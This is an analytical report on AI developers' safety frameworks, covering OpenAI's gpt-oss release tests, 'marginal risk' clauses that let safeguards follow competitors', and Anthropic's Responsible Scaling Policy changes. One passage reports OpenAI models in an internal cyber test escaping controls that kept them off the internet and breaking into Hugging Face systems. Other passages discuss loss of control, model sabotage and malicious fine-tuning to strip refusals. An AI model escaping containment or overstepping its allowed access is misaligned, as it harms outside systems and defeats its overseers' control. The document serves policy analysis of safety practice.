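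METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to a confidential draft, though it says it did not change its conclusions. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review is evidence that the experiment was sound, but not that publishing them was wise.

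### Would either test have been enough?

gpt-oss passed both tests, so the case does not show which one OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted.

The release would have passed if judged by the threshold test alone. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cyberattacks. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats, beyond what they could do without it. This test is closer to an anchored baseline, since OpenAI's framework gives the tools of 2021 as its example of what people already had.

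Fine-tuned gpt-oss may have been only slightly below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. METR described o3 as close to that threshold, and fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology.

Outsiders cannot tell how narrow the margin was, because OpenAI has not published its criteria for High. When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI first described a holistic judgement and later mentioned internal thresholds it had set in advance, but it did not share them. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. That would also help outsiders notice baseline drift.

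OpenAI judged that gpt-oss passed the open-model test, considered alone. It reported that on most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning of its own. But the result depends on how large an advance must be to count as significant, and OpenAI gave no figure. A rule against any measurable advance would have blocked the release because gpt-oss showed one on TroubleshootingBench.

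The open-model test has no upper limit, like any test with a moving baseline. Once open-weight models could help novices make biological weapons, the test would not stop the release of an equally helpful new one. The threshold test would, but only if the developer treated failing either test as enough to block release. Wallace and colleagues recognised that a series of small steps could reach High or beyond, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

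The open-model test does guard against a mistake described earlier. Its baseline excludes closed models, so OpenAI could not argue that releasing a model with some ability added nothing just because o3 already had that ability.

### A baseline that moved during the assessment

OpenAI's baseline rose before the company had finished its tests. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. By then SecureBio had already completed its tests, in which the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. OpenAI then cited its own tests of the two newer models as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

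The scores in the table show roughly how much the newer models changed the comparison. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 by 7.0 points, and adding Kimi K2 to the comparison cut that lead to 1.1. On the written answers, gpt-oss was already behind DeepSeek R1. On the two troubleshooting tests, DeepSeek R1 remained the best of the other open-weight models, so gpt-oss's leads of 4.4 and 7.3 points did not change. The newer models therefore strengthened OpenAI's case on tacit knowledge but not on laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss was furthest ahead.

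Adding the newer models was reasonable, since attackers could use them too. But it also made releasing the same gpt-oss weights easier to justify within a single assessment, even though they were no safer than before.

### From gpt-oss to Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model did not present a risk of material uplift beyond what open-weight models already offered. This is a later example of the same reasoning, but it doesn't show a chain in which each developer cites the previous one.

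Inkling is linked to gpt-oss mainly through the method used to test it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes fine-tuning Inkling to find its worst-case capabilities, cites Wallace and colleagues, and credits OpenAI with the framework for such tests. The open-weight models in Inkling's published comparison of test scores are Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but gpt-oss is not included.

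Those models show how far the baseline had moved in eleven months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9 percent without tools, Inkling scored 29.7 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 40.1 percent. The exam tests general knowledge rather than dangerous capabilities, but the scores show that a developer in July 2026 could publish a much stronger model than gpt-oss and still be well behind the best open-weight model.

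Inkling probably did not raise the baseline much, because stronger open-weight models were already available. Thinking Machines did not treat that as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or how easy it is to access and customise, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged leaving such factors out of their estimate of marginal risk. Ease of use could matter for gpt-oss, because the larger model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on a computer with 16, while Inkling needs at least 600. A model that does not raise the best test scores can still give an ability to people who lack the hardware for larger models.

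Open-weight models can also help the next developer reach the new baseline, so one release can make another model easier to build as well as easier to justify. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5.

The gpt-oss case alone cannot show how Meta, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba justified their later releases, but the baseline can drift even if no developer cites another. Kimi K2 entered OpenAI's baseline because people could download it, regardless of how Moonshot had assessed its risks.

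### How long the result lasts

In OpenAI's defence, malicious fine-tuning is a much stricter test than counting refusals. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match, and it published enough detail for others to criticise the comparison. The three Chinese models would also have remained available if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will cede the field to China. Such models could help ordinary users, who may well choose a safer model if it is good enough, but they would do less to stop attackers, who can choose whichever model is most useful to them.

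The test's main weakness is that its result is temporary, but the weights cannot be recalled once released. Wallace and colleagues measured what they could get the model to do in 2025, using small training sets and fairly simple tools. Access to a web browser and training to use it raised the model's tacit-knowledge score from 67.0 to 75.4, while the extra biology data added only 0.3 points. Better tools could therefore make the same weights more dangerous. OpenAI described its cyber results as probable lower bounds for this reason.

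Someone could also retrain the model more heavily than OpenAI did. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, a case OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider. Wallace and colleagues did find that halving some of the biology data in the original training had no clear effect on the model's performance, so an attacker may gain little by restoring it. They did not test this directly, and they list further training on the missing data as one reason their estimate could be too low.

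If OpenAI repeated the two tests on gpt-oss today, the threshold test would be harder to pass, because people have better tools and methods for getting dangerous help out of the same weights. But the open-model test would be easier, because other developers have since published much stronger models.

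## Company rules that let safeguards follow a competitor's

OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to weaken the safeguards on a dangerous model if another developer has a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI did not need this rule for gpt-oss, because it judged the model too weak to require the stronger safeguards. Other companies have related rules. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

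### OpenAI's marginal risk clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must have them during development too.

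A section headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in one of these areas if another leading developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a system exists and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

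When OpenAI's framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The framework's clause does cover Critical models, but a rival's release alone would not be enough.

If every company adopted OpenAI's clause, the requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would stop two companies from taking turns undercutting each other, because the less protective one would have no grounds for going lower. But the most careless developer would still set the minimum for everyone. If that developer publishes weights with no working safeguards, almost any protection would satisfy this requirement. The clause also does not oblige OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the other developer later improves its own, so it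 can work as a ratchet.

OpenAI's documents differ on what triggers the clause. The framework refers to a developer that might "develop or release" a dangerous system, while the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a release. The difference matters because attackers get little help from a model that only its developer can use.

A competitor's model can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The framework does not specify whether a careless competitor should make the group more lenient or more cautious. If the group became more lenient, OpenAI could release a model with weaker safeguards without formally lowering its requirements,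 so it would not have to announce anything.

### Whether OpenAI has kept or used the clause

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. It contains no marginal risk clause, and it commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. But it did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the marginal risk clause in that earlier framework remained in effect.

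The newer framework could limit OpenAI's use of the clause. Where both apply, OpenAI would have to keep the remaining risk acceptable even after a competitor had lowered its safeguards. The protection this gives depends on what OpenAI counts as acceptable, and OpenAI may draw on market analyses and experience with other deployed models in its assessments.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

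In its best-documented recent decision, OpenAI tightened its safeguards instead of loosening them as the clause allows. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training while the company strengthened its controls, partly because its forthcoming Astra model might reach Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI could have cited GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards, to argue for weaker protection, at least on its less capable models.

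None of these documents announces a reduction in safeguards under the clause. OpenAI may still have used the clause, since it could have acknowledged a reduction in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a model.

### How the other companies' rules differ

Anthropic has a clause similar to OpenAI's. The table compares OpenAI's rule with those of four other companies, as they stood in October 2025.

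| Company | What the comparison can change | What the company compares its model with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards a dangerous model needs | A High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The level of security for a model's weights | Publicly available models with weaker security |
| Meta | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold | What would happen without this particular model |
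| Microsoft | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | Current tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Whether a model crosses a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the view that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry applies them. It also allowed itself to lower security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. This replaced the general condition on its commitments with a narrower one on protecting weights from theft.

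Meta's rule goes furthest because it applies to the critical threshold itself. A model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies release equally capable models and either one would be enough for an attacker, neither model is uniquely enabling, even though together they make the attack possible. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice. They also note that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below the threshold. If this leads Meta to release a model with weaker safeguards, other companies can cite that model when they assess their own.

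Microsoft also lets the comparison affect its danger threshold. Its baseline is the open-weight models *currently* available, so it rises whenever someone releases a better one. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" is harder to interpret. If it means search engines and similar technology, the baseline moves slowly, but if it includes other AI models, Amazon's threshold drifts like Microsoft's.

### The case for following a competitor

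OpenAI argues that a competitor's unprotected model limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a terrorist can download a model that answers any question about making a pathogen, blocking those questions on an equally capable closed model may protect nobody. The blocking would still turn away some legitimate researchers and take up staff and computing power that the company could put toward more useful protections.

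These costs can be large. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. (This monitoring was meant to catch misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models during training and testing, so a careless competitor would not make it pointless.)

The argument is especially strong for security against theft, the subject of Google DeepMind's rule, because few people would bother to steal a model if they could download one just as good.

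Competition is another argument for these rules, although Williams and colleagues note that it isn't explicit in any of the frameworks. If strict safeguards drive customers to a careless developer, the careful company loses money and more people use the less safe model. Such a company may abandon an unconditional promise anyway, and a published rule with conditions is better than a promise it quietly breaks. However, Williams and colleagues suggest that strict safeguards may also benefit a company commercially, by attracting customers and staff and preparing it for later regulation.

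### What a company would have to establish

To lower its safeguards on these grounds, a company must establish that the other model has crossed a capability threshold and lacks equivalent safeguards, and that the change would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies make these judgements.

Companies find it hard to measure dangerous capabilities even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before determining whether the model definitely required them. To assess a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published claims, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. For example, a US government test did not support Z.ai's claims about the coding ability of GLM-5.2.

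If a company is unsure whether its own model is dangerous, assuming that it is leads to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has done this when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But making the same assumption about a competitor's model gives a company a reason to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore important, because it should prevent the company from lowering its safeguards when a competitor's model is only possibly dangerous.

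A competitor's safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's framework counts training a model to refuse, monitoring users, and restricting access to trusted people as safeguards. A tester who gets a harmful answer from a competitor's model might conclude that the model is unprotected, without knowing that the competitor would have detected and banned a real attacker. Companies may keep such measures secret for security reasons. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for evaluating even their own safeguards.

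Both judgements are much easier to make about an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, test its abilities and try to remove its refusals. OpenAI could therefore meet its confirmation requirement most easily when a competitor has published weights, which is also when the baseline cannot come back down.

Finally, the company must decide what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, and how far it can reduce each safeguard without causing one. OpenAI gives no figure. If a company had an 80 percent chance of being right about each of the three points, and its errors were independent, its chance of being right about all three would be only 51 percent. Commercial pressure would probably also bias the errors towards weaker safeguards.

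### Which misuse stays the same

Even if a company correctly judges a competitor's model and its safeguards, weakening its own safeguards can increase misuse. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which misuse would stay the same: attackers know about the competitor's model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using the two models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

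An invented example shows how much the first two matter. Suppose 100 people want to misuse AI and all of them can use OpenAI's model, but only 20 know about an equally capable unprotected model and can get it running. If OpenAI's safeguards stop everyone who tries, those 20 still get help from the other model. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards until they stop only one person in ten, 72 of the other 80 also get help, from OpenAI's model. The total rises from 20 to 92, even though OpenAI's safeguards are still more protective than the other developer's.

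A skilled, well-funded group probably knows about the alternatives and can switch. Novices, whom OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is about, are less likely to do either. Companies that host open-weight models make switching easier because users need no special hardware. OpenAI must also acknowledge a change publicly, which could alert attackers to the other model and to the weaker safeguards on OpenAI's own.

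The third condition fails if the models have different strengths. An attacker might use one to plan an operation and another to write the software for it, doing more harm than with either alone. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research on how people can misuse combinations of individually safe models. An assessor who compares only the two models' overall abilities would miss this risk.

### Accidents and loss of control

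Every unsafe model adds to the risk of accidents, so a competitor's carelessness is no reason for a company to weaken its own protections against accidents. The same may be true of structural risks, which come from the way AI changes the institutions and incentives around it.

Loss-of-control risks also add up, so a company can raise the total substantially while staying more protective than its competitor. Suppose the competitor's model has a 1 percent chance of causing loss of control, and OpenAI's safeguards keep the chance from its own model at 0.1 percent. If the risks are independent, the total is about 1.1 percent. If OpenAI lets the chance from its model rise to 0.9 percent, it is still more protective than the competitor, but the total rises to about 1.9 percent.

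An increase of that size should fail OpenAI's separate requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully. But the clause covers self-improvement as well as misuse, and it does not distinguish safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions). OpenAI's framework makes that distinction elsewhere, so the company could limit the clause to safeguards against malicious users.

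During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Weaker controls at another company would not have made the break-in less harmful, so a competitor's conduct is irrelevant to this kind of safeguard.

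### Who is responsible when several companies contribute

Meta's test is whether a catastrophe would occur without one particular model. Lawyers call this "but-for" causation, and Williams and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a worker exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine. If courts accepted this argument from all five, nobody would be held responsible, so courts in some jurisdictions hold each company liable.

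A company that follows a careless competitor could face similar claims. Its position might be especially weak if it had recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and later reduced them, because it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The public acknowledgement that OpenAI requires of itself would help outsiders hold it to account, but could also be used as evidence against it in court. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and the outcome would depend on the jurisdiction.

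### The comparison with other hazardous work

Other dangerous industries rarely allow a company to excuse its own risks by pointing to someone else's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A post on LessWrong makes the same objection with the example of laboratories that modify dangerous viruses. If a careless laboratory has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month, finding a second, equally careless laboratory does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Over a year, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 11 percent with one laboratory and 21 percent with two.

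Biosecurity is also a partial counterexample. According to Williams and colleagues, people in that field occasionally reason that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, whereas an AI company that uses a clause like OpenAI's judges for itself how much risk it adds.

In the LessWrong discussion, one reader replied that nobody justifies building advanced AI this way, and that developers build it because they think their own involvement improves the odds of a good future. The post's writer answered that the post criticized institutions' use of marginal risk, not anyone's personal motives. The companies' frameworks support the writer on this point. Whatever their reasons for building AI, the companies apply the idea to the safeguards on their most dangerous models.

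The writer accepted a different correction. The post had suggested that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total risk. The reader's earlier example of three reckless developers showed that this estimate can be badly wrong when catastrophe is already very likely.

The writer replied that with odds that bad, even a selfish developer would have reason not to start. The situation would then resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each party prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, so developers would mainly need assurance that the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, so developers would need someone to enforce an agreement. A clause that lets safeguards follow a competitor's offers little assurance, because a single careless developer can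 trigger it.

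## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training and releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if it paused while careless competitors carried on.

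### From emergency exception to general rule

The first version, in September 2023, set AI Safety Levels that required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It could loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic promised to consult governments and publicly justify any such decision.

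Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, and its lack of equivalent safeguards put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

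Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has updated it four times since. The table lists the changes that matter most here.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commitment to pause, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Exception for a competitor without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
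| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; company plans separated from recommendations to the industry; regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports |
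| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research; high-level disclosure of redactions |

Anthropic loosened some rules for reasons unrelated to competitors. Before version 2.0, for example, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic then decided that the level of ability it had first specified did not justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. In May 2025, the month it first put its third safety level (ASL-3) into force, Anthropic stopped requiring that level to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping than to obtain a stolen one. A rule that fixed the baseline would not have prevented either change.

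### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described the old policy as a partial success. It said that the need to comply had pushed it to develop better classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and that the burden of meeting ASL-3 had proved manageable. But the thresholds had not produced the agreement about danger that the company had hoped for.

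Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it could not persuade governments or other companies to act on such unclear evidence.

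Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the higher safety levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it changed the policy before reaching those levels.

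The case for version 3.0 depends on what competitors would do, because waiting looks harmful only if they would keep developing AI in the meantime. A company with no competitors could wait until an impossible requirement became possible to meet.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. The company reasons that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and promote the public benefit.

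In an invented example of how this could work, developer A has fairly good safeguards and developer B has poor ones. If only B continues, the chance of a catastrophe that year is 4 percent. If A continues too, its own models add 0.5 percentage points, but its research and example make B safer and cut B's contribution to 3 percent. The table gives the total risk in percent, approximated by adding the two contributions because they are small.

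| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | 4.0 |
| A continues | 0.5 | 3.5 |

A should pause if B pauses, but if B continues, A makes the world safer by continuing too. An unconditional promise by A to pause would raise the total risk by half a point if B continued anyway, while a promise to pause if B does could help remove the risk altogether. This resembles the stag hunt described earlier, in which each side mainly needs assurance that the other will cooperate.

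The result depends on A making B safer. A lowers the total by continuing only if it reduces B's risk by more than its own models add. But A's work may also help B advance faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, acknowledges that competitors may distil the company's models or infer its methods, and that its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. If this raises B's contribution from 3 to 3.7 percent, the total with both continuing is 4.2 percent, and A should pause even if B does not. Anthropic writes that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall.

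B can make the same argument if it believes its own safeguards are better. Both developers then continue, and each cites the other to argue that continuing is good for the world.

Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

### What Anthropic still commits to

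Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of Anthropic's models may be able to help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for these models whatever its competitors do. Under OpenAI's clause, a careless competitor could give OpenAI grounds to weaken its protections. In a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI of 2023 as an example baseline.

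At higher levels of capability, Anthropic's own plans are less demanding than its recommendations. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can dramatically accelerate research, every developer make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For its own part, it plans ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports on the results, but it does not guarantee that these will be enough.

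An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. The first concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has catastrophic risk under control. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

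The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.

The third pushes safeguards upward and is not limited to highly capable models. If any competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything to do so.

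Neither promise to delay applies if one close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether its competitors are careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a commitment applies. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to have grounds for lowering its safeguards. Version 3.4 reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has evidence about its competitors.

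The gap may matter soon. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

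If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, the policy may require it to delay, depending on how close its competitors are and how safe they can show themselves to be. The filing left this question open because Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

### When marginal risk carries the decision

Anthropic may still justify a decision by marginal risk. But the policy sets conditions for when Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and defends going ahead partly by citing the risk that other systems pose anyway.

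Anthropic must then explain publicly how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must describe any benefits of keeping its existing models or developing stronger ones. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, a requirement similar to the lobbying duty in version 2.0.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The trustees therefore have less to gain personally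 from a release than the executives do. But the policy sets no limit on the risk they may approve and does not define a "major role".

Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite by the blogger thezvi, treats this candour as the main purpose of the Risk Reports. Such candour is a useful defence against slow drift. Anthropic must publish a new report every three to six months.

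Anthropic's measure of absolute risk could still understate the danger. In the February report, absolute risk means the risk if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. If some real competitors have equally capable models and weaker safeguards, the actual risk is higher. Anthropic could therefore report a low absolute risk when the actual risk is high, and the extra conditions on marginal risk would not apply.

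### What the Risk Reports relied on

The February report did not rely on marginal risk. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and said this rating applied to both marginal and absolute risk.

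Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks because these risks were low and being a leading company let it do useful things, such as developing safety methods and advising governments. It expects the argument from benefits to become "more load-bearing" if the risks rise. That argument could justify more risk without any comparison with competitors' models. Anthropic already doubted whether it could make the risk from novel weapons very low without depriving society of too much beneficial biology research.

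In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case for one of the low ratings, the section on automated research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its analysis was not rigorous enough. Such weaknesses also matter for marginal risk, because the stricter procedure starts only when Anthropic itself judges the absolute risk to be high.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also covers both kinds of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Because the ratings in both areas were low, Anthropic did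 not need to excuse a high risk by pointing to its competitors.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. With a margin that small, the threshold's exact wording matters a great deal, and Anthropic had revised it on 8 July. The revision clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

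The August report also disclosed a failure unrelated to competitors. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the services through which contractors rated its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these services and generated around 133 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had cited these classifiers among its main protections against weapons misuse. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, as thezvi points out.

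### The response to version 3.0

Karnofsky (2026) defended the new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day Anthropic released it. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. But Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a binding promise.

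Anthropic reinforces that impression in version 3.4, where it describes the previous policy as a commitment to reach acceptable absolute risk whatever other developers did. That description leaves out the competitor exception in version 2.0.

GovAI gave the rewrite a mixed review. It says company safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. That influence is also a reason for concern, because Anthropic wrote the first such framework, and a retreat by Anthropic could lower the standards that lawmakers and competitors consider realistic.

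On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners.

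Anthropic's chief executive restated the company's position on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) argued that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also wanted to slow development, and proposed legislation to do so. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had by then paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

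Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, and it may lengthen the delay over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this wholly inadequate and compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, for which the delays would total 84 days.

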